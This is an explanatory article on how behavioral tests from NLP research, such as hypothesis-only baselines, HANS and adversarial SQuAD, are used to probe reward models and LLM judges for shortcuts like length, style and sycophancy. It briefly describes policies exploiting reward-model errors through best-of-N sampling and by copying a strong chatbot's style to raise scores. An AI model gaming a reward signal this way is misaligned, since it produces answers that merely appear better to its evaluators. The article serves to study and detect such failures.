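# Behavioral Tests from NLP as Precedents for Probing Reward Models

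## Reward models, judges and behavioral tests

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers meant to indicate better responses. Developers train it on comparisons between responses, then use its scores to train a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) or to choose among that model's outputs. An LLM judge is a language model given written instructions to grade a response or pick the better of two. Both are used in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive.

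Both can also fail in a way familiar to researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Between about 2016 and 2022, these researchers kept finding text classifiers that reached high benchmark accuracy by relying on patterns in the dataset that had little to do with the task. To catch such classifiers, they built tests that control the input and check whether the output is what it should be. Researchers now run the same kinds of tests on reward models and judges.

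### From preference pairs to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. A labeler sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The dataset stores that response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The labeler is often a person, though some datasets take the label from an automatic check or another language model. The labels don't include scores, so scores have to be inferred from the comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952.

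As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Bradley-Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number at all, this becomes:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82, so the model predicts that labelers will choose A over B about 82% of the time. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50%.

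Training adjusts the network to fit these predictions to the labels by minimizing the loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the labeler in the example chose A, the loss is about 0.20, and training pushes A's score up and B's down only slightly. If the labeler chose B, the loss is about 1.70, and the push is in the opposite direction and about four and a half times as strong.

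The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both does not change the result. A score of 2.0 therefore means little by itself. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) avoid comparing score margins across reward models because each model has its own scale.

The loss also doesn't capture *why* the labeler chose a response, which causes most of the problems described below. Any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses across the dataset will lower the loss, whether it is correctness, politeness or word count.

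A reward model is usually an existing language model with a small extra layer on top, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number.

### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses to prompts. The reward model scores each response, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the original model.

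Best-of-N sampling is simple and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy produces N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. That response may be a good answer, or it may be one the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that a larger N can make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes. For example, if the reward model badly overrates one response in a hundred, a sample of 4 has about a 4% chance of containing such a response, and a sample of 200 has about an 87% chance.

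LLM judges came into wide use for evaluating which of two chatbots gives better answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe three setups, in which the judge compares two answers and names a winner or a tie, grades a single answer, or grades an answer using a reference solution. In their comparison prompt, they tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. Such a judge needs no preference pairs for training, and it can explain its verdict in words instead of giving only a score.

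In that study GPT-4, then the strongest judge available, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. That result did a lot to get language models accepted as judges. But when GPT-4 judged pairs of similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. The test was hard, because some of the answers were so alike that people could not tell them apart either. All the judges in the study are also long out of date.

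Developers now also use judges to label preference data, so a judge's errors can pass into a reward model trained on those labels.

### RewardBench

Most people evaluating a reward model start with RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with a reason for the choice that a person can verify, such as a factual error or a bug. The reward model scores the two responses separately. The item counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher, and accuracy is the percentage of wins. Random scores would give 50%. The size of the gap does not matter, so 2.0 against 1.9 counts the same as 2.0 against −20.

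The benchmark's core has 2,985 such items in four categories. "Chat" contains ordinary requests with a clearly better and a clearly worse response. "Chat Hard" has trick questions and responses that look fine but miss the instruction. "Safety" checks whether refusals score higher for dangerous requests and lower for harmless requests that contain alarming words. "Reasoning" pairs correct math and code with faulty versions. A fifth category, weighted half as much, reuses test sets from older preference datasets.

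The best openly available model scored 89.0 in the 2024 paper, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez list one at 95.0. With scores this close to the maximum, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a successor, *RewardBench 2*. It mostly uses new prompts written by real users, and in most categories it offers one correct response and three incorrect ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The best entry in the 2025 paper, a reward model, scored 84.1, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5.

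### Why held-out accuracy can miss a shortcut

The usual way to test a machine-learning model is to collect a dataset, split it at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the part held out. This catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that has learned a wrong rule that happens to work on the whole dataset.

Suppose a team of labelers compares 1,000 pairs of responses and always chooses the more accurate one, which is also always the longer one. A developer trains a reward model on 800 pairs and holds out 200. The training could produce Model Q, which scores accuracy, or Model L, which counts words. Both would rank the chosen response higher in all 200 held-out pairs, and testing on another 10,000 pairs with the same property would not show which model the developer has.

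A single pair from outside the held-out set can distinguish Model Q from Model L, which the whole held-out set could not do. Suppose the prompt asks for the chemical symbol of sodium. One response is "Na", and the other is a confident paragraph on why the symbol is "So". Model Q gives "Na" the higher score, and Model L gives it to the paragraph.

Length is an *artifact* in this dataset, a feature that predicts the label because of how the dataset was built rather than because of the task itself. Model L's word-counting rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on the training distribution but is not the intended task. Each needs its own evidence, because a dataset can be full of artifacts that a particular model never learned to use.

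Real datasets are noisier than the toy one, which makes the problem harder to see. Lambert and colleagues report that some older preference test sets have accuracy ceilings between 60 and 70% because human labelers disagree so often. If the longer response wins in 65% of the pairs in such a set, a program that only counts words scores 65%, about the same as a reward model that has learned nearly all there is to learn.

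In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment of this sort with images. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. As they point out, nothing in the training images indicated that shape was what mattered. They also argue that making a dataset much larger does not remove opportunities for such shortcuts.

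Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) apply this account to reward models in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. The shortcuts they consider are length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. Formally, they describe a reward model with a shortcut as much less likely to rank the chosen response above the rejected one on data where the shortcut feature no longer correlates with the label than on data like its training set.

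RewardBench is better protected than a random split, since its makers gathered pairs from many sources and included some meant to mislead. The leading model of 2024 scored 96.9 on Chat but only 76.8 on Chat Hard. Still, an average over known categories is little evidence of how a model responds to a feature that nobody varied on purpose. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with the models' results on other tests. The scores correlated strongly with accuracy on the researchers' own labeled tests of safety, morality and ethics (0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but their correlation with the avoidance of gender stereotypes was −0.37. With 24 models, that negative correlation is too weak to conclude that better reward models are *more* prone to gender stereotypes, but a high RewardBench score is not evidence that a model avoids them.

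### Behavioral tests

A behavioral test is a controlled input for which the tester already knows the correct reaction. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers check what a program does with a given input without looking at its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought it into NLP under that name in *Beyond Accuracy*, partly because held-out datasets "contain the same biases as the training data". The tester doesn't need a model's weights, so the method also works on commercial systems. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, find the same motive in several other branches of AI: two systems can score roughly the same on a single metric when a test of their behavior shows that they differ.

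In their study of judges, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that included a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding any information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. The new answer was longer but no better, so a sound judge should not rate it higher. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each did so 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. This behavioral test doesn't require anyone to rate the original answers, because it depends only on how the two versions compare.

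The tests from NLP fall into four families:

- Partial-input baselines hide part of the input and measure how much of the label a model can still predict from the rest; if the hidden part is essential to the task, the result should be close to guessing.
- Challenge sets collect examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, like the sodium pair above.
- Edit-based tests, which include contrast sets and minimal pairs, make a small change to an example whose effect on the correct output is known.
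- Capability checklists, after Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList, break a task into the skills it needs and test each one with its own simple cases and edits.

### One correct label, many acceptable answers

These tests depend on someone knowing in advance how the model should react. That was mostly easy for the tasks NLP researchers studied. A film review is positive or negative, for example, and changing the name of the cinema does not change its sentiment.

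Many chatbot prompts have more than one valid response. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) filtered a large collection of real chatbot queries and had GPT-4o sort them by whether they allow one valid response or several. It classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed, so about three quarters were open-ended. The sample held only short English queries, and a language model did the sorting, so the share in chatbot traffic as a whole may well be different. A request such as "Write a metaphor about time" has no correct label, and not everyone would agree on which of two good metaphors is better. Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings per item and found that reward models and judges matched the ratings less well on responses of similar overall quality that divided the raters.

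Behavioral testing assumes one correct label, but most prompts have many acceptable answers, so it is unclear how much of the method carries over to reward models. With a classifier, a tester can check whether an edit changes the label. A reward score changes a little after almost any edit, so the tester must also decide how large a change counts as a fault.

Malik and colleagues partly avoid this problem in the "Ties" category of RewardBench 2, which has 102 prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow". They check that every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and that the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. They don't pick a winner between correct answers such as "red" and "green". This works because a person can list all the colors of the rainbow, but the same method wouldn't work for metaphors about time because nobody can list them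 all.

Sometimes the prompt determines whether there is a correct reaction. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models on pairs of described situations, one more pleasant than the other. Of the five models they studied closely, the one with the highest RewardBench score did worse than guessing when the prompt was a fixed, general question, giving the more pleasant situation the higher score in 41.7% of pairs. When the prompt instead asked for a pleasant situation, which made the more pleasant one the right answer, the same model scored it higher in 69.3% of the same pairs.

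## Hypothesis-only classifiers and reward models that do not see the prompt

If the right score for a response depends on the prompt, a tester can hide the prompt and see how the reward model scores the response without it. This idea predates reward models. In 2018, two groups of NLP researchers hid half the input in a task called natural language inference (NLI), and their classifiers still got about two thirds of the answers right on the field's best-known dataset.

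### Labels that leak into the hypothesis

An NLI system takes two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how the second relates to the first. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a street corner" entails "A person is making music", contradicts "A man is asleep in bed", and is neutral with respect to "A man is playing to pay his rent".

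Most of the work at the time used SNLI, with about 570,000 sentence pairs, or MultiNLI, with about 430,000 pairs from a wider range of texts. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Every premise therefore appears with all three labels, so the premise alone doesn't help predict the label. But a hypothesis can contain clues to its label, because the worker knew the label before writing the sentence.

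Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. They used fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by the words and short word sequences in it. The classifier correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples. On MultiNLI, it correctly labeled 53.9% of examples from genres in its training data and 52.3% of those from new genres. Always guessing the most common label gives 34 to 35%.

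Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got similar results with a stronger classifier in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They took InferSent, a neural network that turns each of the two sentences into a vector and classifies the pair, and removed the half that reads the premise. The remaining model had an accuracy of about 69% on SNLI and 55% on MultiNLI. They tested this hypothesis-only approach on ten NLI datasets, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six.

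Hypothesis-only classifiers could exploit the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write a false sentence quickly, workers tended to negate something, so "nobody" and "no" indicate contradiction. SNLI's premises are photo captions, so "sleeping" also indicates contradiction because it contradicts almost any activity in a caption, as does "cat" because so many of the captions are about dogs. For a true sentence, workers made the premise vaguer, writing "animal" for "dog" or "outdoors" for a particular place. For a neutral one, they added something the premise leaves open, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad", which also made neutral hypotheses longer, on average, than entailed ones.

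These marks are now easy to find automatically. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used GPT-4o to read unlabeled examples and propose surface patterns as short pieces of code. It then ran the code over 5,000 MultiNLI pairs and kept the patterns whose link to a label held up on examples set aside for checking. When the hypothesis contains a word such as "no", "never" or "don't", the label is contradiction 53% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. When the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise, the label is neutral 60% of the time.

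The accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier is evidence of artifacts in the dataset, not of a shortcut in any particular NLI system. Gururangan and colleagues also had indirect evidence about systems. Three leading models that read both texts were roughly 15 points less accurate on the SNLI examples that fastText got wrong than on the full test set. Ravuru and Srivastava tested systems more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If a model's probability for the label associated with that pattern then dropped, the model had been using the pattern. BERT, an older language model that many researchers turn into classifiers, used nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a better-trained relative, used six, although both had learned from the same data.

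### A failed baseline does not clear a dataset

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) explain in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* why a dataset can still contain artifacts when a hypothesis-only classifier trained on it scores near chance. After 2018 it had become tempting to declare a dataset clean on the basis of such a score.

Someone could take a dataset with two labels, entailment and contradiction, and add a random letter, A or B, to each premise. They could then add a letter to each hypothesis that matches the premise's letter for entailment and differs from it for contradiction. The hypothesis's letter is random when read alone, so a hypothesis-only classifier would score 50%, while a model that reads both texts could score 100% by comparing the letters. Feng and colleagues built artificial datasets on this principle. They then looked for shortcuts of this kind in SNLI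 and found that a classifier given the hypothesis and one word of the premise could solve some of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had gotten wrong.

Word overlap is a well-known shortcut in NLI. Ravuru and Srivastava report that when more than half the words of the shorter text also occur in the other, the MultiNLI label is entailment 54% of the time, and that both BERT and RoBERTa used this overlap. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis can't measure this overlap.

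The equivalent for a reward model would be scoring responses higher for repeating the prompt's words. Hiding the prompt would remove this cue and lower accuracy, and a tester could easily mistake the drop for evidence that the reward model had understood the prompt.

### A response can be bad by itself

When a hypothesis-only classifier *succeeds* on an NLI dataset, on the other hand, its success must come from how people collected the pairs, because the label describes a relation between two texts. "A man is asleep in bed" contradicts some premises and follows from others, and the makers of a dataset could pair it with either.

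Preference labels also depend on both a prompt and a response, but a response can be bad regardless of the prompt. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false whatever the question was. An insult, an arithmetic error or an answer that breaks off mid-word is also bad whatever the prompt. A person who saw only the two responses would therefore often pick the right one, and for good reasons.

Suppose that in 40% of a dataset's pairs the rejected response has a flaw that is visible without the prompt, and that nobody could decide the other 60% without the prompt. A careful grader who sees only the responses gets the first group right and guesses on the rest, for an expected accuracy of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70. A program that counts words might also score 70% on the same pairs. A reward model's score of 70% without the prompt is therefore not evidence of an artifact unless someone has estimated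 what a careful grader could score under the same condition.

Sentiment classification has the same property. Ravuru and Srivastava's method flagged words such as "terrible" and "excellent" as strong predictors of the label in film reviews. They point out that these words predict the label because they are what the task measures, although Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single feature should be informative on its own. When GPT-4o removed the words but kept the sentiment, BERT's probabilities changed by less than one percentage point on average.

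*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which reward models lacked the information that decides the label. The benchmark contains 2,830 questions, each with a list of what a particular user wants from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen response that follows the list and a rejected response that avoids it. In the main test, the reward models and judges saw neither the list nor anything else about the user. Most of them still beat the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached between 72% and 76%, depending on the subject.

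Ma and colleagues' explanation is that much of what one user wants is what anybody would want. Their human ratings support this. Although they describe the two sets of responses as equivalent in general quality, raters gave the chosen responses 4.89 to 4.97 for helpfulness on a five-point scale and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. A grader who knows nothing about the user therefore has a legitimate reason to prefer the chosen responses.

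### Math reward models without the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input to reward models that grade solutions to math problems. Unlike the models described so far, these learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect instead of from preference pairs, and their score estimates the probability that the solution is right. The 2018 tests trained new models, but here the researchers hid the question from reward models that were already trained, so the results are about those models and not about a dataset.

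The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question, scored each solution with the full input and again with an altered input, and recorded the absolute difference between the two scores. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing the second half of the solution often changed them more than removing the first half, and removing everything except the final answer changed them most. Replacing the question with one from another problem changed the scores more than deleting it did, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them even more, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

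They then ranked 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions to the same question by score and compared the rankings before and after each change, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. At every sample size, removing the question changed the rankings least.

Best-of-N sampling depends on the ranking. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four math test sets. The first column uses a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model as the policy and a small reward model. The other two use a much weaker Llama policy, one with an outcome reward model, which grades the whole solution, and the other with a process reward model, which grades each step.

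| Input to the reward model | Qwen policy, N=16 | Llama policy, outcome model, N=8 | Llama policy, process model, N=8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues emphasize the first column, where removing the question lowers performance by 0.4 points. They conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that people have overstated the role of understanding the question.

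The first column is weak evidence because the reward model adds only 2.1 points there even with the full input, which leaves little gain to lose. The results are also noisy at this scale. On MATH500, one of the four test sets, removing the question at N=8 raised accuracy from 84.6 to 86.4. The Llama columns are more useful because the reward model makes a large difference in them. The outcome model adds 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, and the process model adds 8.2 and 6.3. Removing the question therefore eliminates roughly a quarter of the benefit.

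It isn't surprising that most of it survives, because a written solution usually restates the problem. If one begins "Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5, so he has 12 − 5 = 8 left", a reader can reconstruct the question and see the mistake. The question also matters less in best-of-N because all the candidates answer the same one. Any part of the score that depends only on the question, such as its difficulty, adds the same amount to each candidate and cannot change which one wins.

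The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the question matters little. If a reward model ignored the question, it would give a solution the same score under any question. But in the Llama runs, using the wrong question made the result slightly worse than using no reward model. The large effect of changing the numbers also suggests that the question matters. A good grader should react to that change, since a correct solution to the original problem is usually wrong for the altered one, but an absolute difference doesn't show whether the scores of correct solutions went down, as they should have. The evidence is consistent with reward models that check a solution against the question when they have one and judge the solution alone when they don't.

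### Training on half a response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts in a preference dataset but cut every response down to its opening portion. They trained reward models on the shortened pairs, starting each from Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Part of each training response kept | Skywork preference data | RLHFlow preference data |
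|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85 | 65.96 |
| First 50% | 75.88 | 72.16 |
| First 40% | 76.35 | 69.71 |
| First 33% | – | 62.44 |
| First 25% | 69.92 | – |

Removing more than half of the text left RewardBench accuracy unchanged on one dataset, and removing half raised it by six points on the other. Qi and colleagues conclude that chosen and rejected responses differ mostly near the beginning, and that the rest of the text adds noise.

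That doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut, because many answers give their verdict in the first sentence. In the researchers' example, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and both responses answer at once and give the justification afterwards. Refusals are usually obvious from the first few words. Cutting the same percentage of text from both responses also leaves the longer one longer, so length remains a possible artifact.

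The result does give a reason to worry, because a reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response has no training examples of an answer that starts well and goes wrong near the end. Qi and colleagues similarly warn that training on truncated data may improve the metrics while moving the model further from what people value.

### Mismatched prompts and style-only classifiers

When the prompt is removed, the response still contains legitimate signs of quality, such as clarity and accuracy. Pairing the response with an unrelated prompt is a better test because it changes the score the response should get. A clear, accurate recipe for lentil soup is a bad answer to a question about tax returns, and a reward model that still gives it a high score is not using the prompt properly.

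This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a model could detect that soup and taxes are different topics without being able to judge an answer about either. The Contrast Instructions benchmark of Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore uses prompts that resemble each other.

Mismatched prompts can also go into the training data, as in *RRM* (for "robust reward model") by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024). They argue that a preference label can reflect both how well the responses suit the prompt and context-free artifacts, which are features of the two responses that predict the label whatever the prompt was. Ordinary training cannot separate the two, so they add pairs in which one response comes from a different prompt and label the response written for the prompt as chosen. They also add pairs in which both responses come from other prompts and label those as ties. Length and similar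 features do not predict the label across the added pairs. A reward model trained this way from Gemma 2 9B scored about 84% on RewardBench, up from about 81% with ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues' definition is too broad if a response can be bad regardless of the prompt. Accuracy and politeness also predict the label across many prompts, and nobody would want to train a reward model to ignore them. Under the tie rule, an abusive off-topic answer counts as equal to an accurate, civil off-topic answer. The RewardBench result suggests this did little harm overall, perhaps because the training data still includes the original pairs, which reward real quality.

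A style-only classifier tests for artifacts by hiding the content of the responses. Ma and colleagues built two for Personalized RewardBench. One used only how often each of 150 function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", appeared in a response. The other used five measurements: the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of sentences, the average sentence length, the variety of vocabulary and the density of punctuation. Both were simple statistical classifiers, trained on 80% of the users and tested on the rest.

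The function words gave 61 to 65% accuracy and the five measurements 62 to 65%, where chance is 50%. Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone cannot reliably separate chosen from rejected responses, and they offer this as part of their evidence that the benchmark has no stylistic shortcut. But 65% is high for a classifier that uses no nouns. On the arts and entertainment questions, it is higher than the accuracy of nine of the 17 off-the-shelf reward models and judges in the same paper. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, which was trained on the benchmark's own data when the others weren't. The classifier's test set in that category is also small, at about 150 users. Even so, the benchmark seems to contain a stylistic artifact, which would not be very surprising, since the same language model wrote both responses under opposite instructions.

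Ma and colleagues have better evidence on whether reward models exploit it. They had another language model paraphrase every response, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the content, and ran six reward models on the result. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points, so those six models evidently don't depend on particular wording. They might still depend on length or layout, which a paraphrase can leave mostly unchanged.

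### Where preference artifacts come from

In SNLI, people wrote sentences to fit a given label. In most preference datasets, language models write the responses first and the labels are added later, so the artifacts instead come from the models, the way the responses were paired, and the people who labeled them.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the pattern search from *UNMASK* to each category of RewardBench 2. They did not test any reward model on the benchmark, so the patterns are at most possible shortcuts. In the math category, 86% of the responses containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" are correct, although the benchmark is designed so that only about one response in four is correct. The phrase has no bearing on whether the algebra is right. A plausible explanation is that one of the stronger models used to generate the responses often opens that way.

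Other patterns are less serious than they look. In the "Focus" category, which tests whether answers are good and on topic, the odds of being a rejected response are 6.4 times as high for responses of more than 300 words as for shorter ones. But 82% of these long responses are rejected ones, compared with about 75% of all responses. A reward model with the familiar bias towards length would also lose points here, because long responses tend to be the wrong ones.

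In the safety category, 89% of responses containing words like "sorry" are chosen responses. Declining dangerous requests is a large part of what that category tests, so this cue mostly reflects the task itself, as "terrible" does in sentiment classification of film reviews. In the category of prompts with several correct answers, the search flagged the names of the Harry Potter school houses, presumably because they answer one of the prompts. In the category on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns held up.

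Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked at what reward models pick up from the data they train on. They used two collections of conversations in which users had ranked chatbot responses, PRISM and Community. From each they drew 25 overlapping subsets and trained the same small reward model on every one, so that any given preference pair was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. For each pair they calculated:

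memorization = (average probability of the user's choice when the pair was in training) − (average probability when it was not)

If the reward models give the user's choice a probability of 0.90 after training on the pair and 0.35 after training without it, the memorization score is 0.55. A score near zero means that training on the pair made little difference, either because the models had learned a general rule that covers it or because they failed on it both times. The researchers then described each pair by 84 features of the responses, along with information about the users and chatbots, and measured which best predicted the scores.

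In PRISM, whose responses come from 21 chatbots, the strongest predictor was which chatbot had written the response. The reward models were not given the chatbots' names and must have identified them by style. They consistently scored some chatbots higher, roughly in line with the users' preferences. When a user had chosen the response of a usually less popular chatbot, the reward models did badly on the pair unless they had trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as the reward models learning to associate a chatbot's mannerisms with quality and then memorizing the exceptions.

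That association is partly reasonable, since better chatbots tend to write better answers. It becomes a problem when a weak chatbot gives the better answer, or when a policy can raise its score by copying a strong chatbot's style without matching the quality of its answers.

Community has no such cue, because all the responses to a message come from the same chatbot. There, information about the user was the second-strongest predictor of memorization. Most of the effect came from people with at most a secondary education. The reward models did much worse on these people's pairs when they hadn't trained on those pairs. The researchers found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or in the topics discussed. The group did differ in recruitment, since almost all of its members joined in a second round that the dataset's makers ran to bring in more people with less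 education.

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized a trait of these users through their prompts and preferences. But the new recruits may have liked different answers, and a reward model trained mostly on other people may have learned those people's taste. The two explanations require different remedies, and average held-out accuracy would not reveal either problem.

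## Test sets built to defeat a suspected shortcut

To test whether a model uses an artifact in its training data, a tester can state the suspected shortcut as a rule, write examples where the rule gives the wrong answer, and check whether the model also gets them wrong. If its errors consistently match the rule's predictions, the model is probably following that rule or a similar one.

### HANS and three rules about shared words

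McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI classifiers were treating shared words as a sign of entailment. They wrote down three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
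- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

All three conclusions are wrong, but the rules work well on the training data. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so a model using the rule would be right in 89% of the cases where it applies. In about half of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation and keep the overlap rule.

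The test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Each rule gives the right label for half of its pairs and the wrong label for the other half. HANS uses nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, because a model could reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. It also merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "non-entailment", so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

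They trained BERT on MultiNLI, where it reached 84% on the ordinary test set. Its accuracy on HANS, in percent, was:

| Rule | Pairs the rule gets right | Pairs the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

The split between the two columns shows that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, as the rules predict. A model that found these sentences confusing would score around 50% in both columns. BERT's average over the six groups, about 55%, is too close to 50% to distinguish the two cases. Three older classifiers had the same pattern.

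The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so the three rules don't explain their mistakes.

BERT did not follow the rules perfectly. It got every pair wrong when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". But it was right 39% of the time on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", which the lexical overlap rule also gets wrong. It had probably learned a looser rule with some exceptions. HANS covers only these three shortcuts, so a model could do well on it and still rely on one that the researchers had not thought of.

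### A misleading sentence added to a paragraph

Two years earlier, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had tested a similar suspicion by adding text to examples from SQuAD, a dataset of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer in SQuAD is a phrase from the paragraph. Jia and Liang suspected that systems looked for a sentence sharing many words with the question and took a phrase of the right type from it.

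One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The accompanying paragraph names John Elway, and a leading system answered correctly. Jia and Liang then added an irrelevant sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

To make such sentences, a program altered the question by replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites, so that the new sentence could not answer the original question. The program then picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one and combined it with the altered question into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. The researchers then tried the remaining sentences on the system and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

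The researchers measured performance with F1, which gives partial credit when a predicted answer shares some words with the correct one. Across 16 published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In a closer analysis of four systems, 96.6% of the new errors were phrases taken from the added sentence, which is strong evidence for the suspected shortcut. When the researchers added a randomly chosen approved sentence, without trying it on any system, human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

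### Retraining on examples like the test

Both groups tried to fix the problem with more training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, and BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% in all six groups. But this doesn't show that BERT had learned the grammar. In another run, they left out the pairs in which a passive sentence entails its active form, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". BERT had gotten all of these right before the extra training and got them all wrong afterward. The passive pairs still in the added data were all non-entailment, so BERT had probably learned to label any pair with a passive premise as non-entailment.

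Jia and Liang found much the same when they trained one system on paragraphs with misleading sentences. Its F1 on their test was 70.4 with that training and 34.8 without it. When they moved the misleading sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2 and the original scored 34.3. The retrained system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid the usual fake answers. A high score on a challenge set is therefore weaker evidence if the model has trained on examples made the same way.

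### LLMBar

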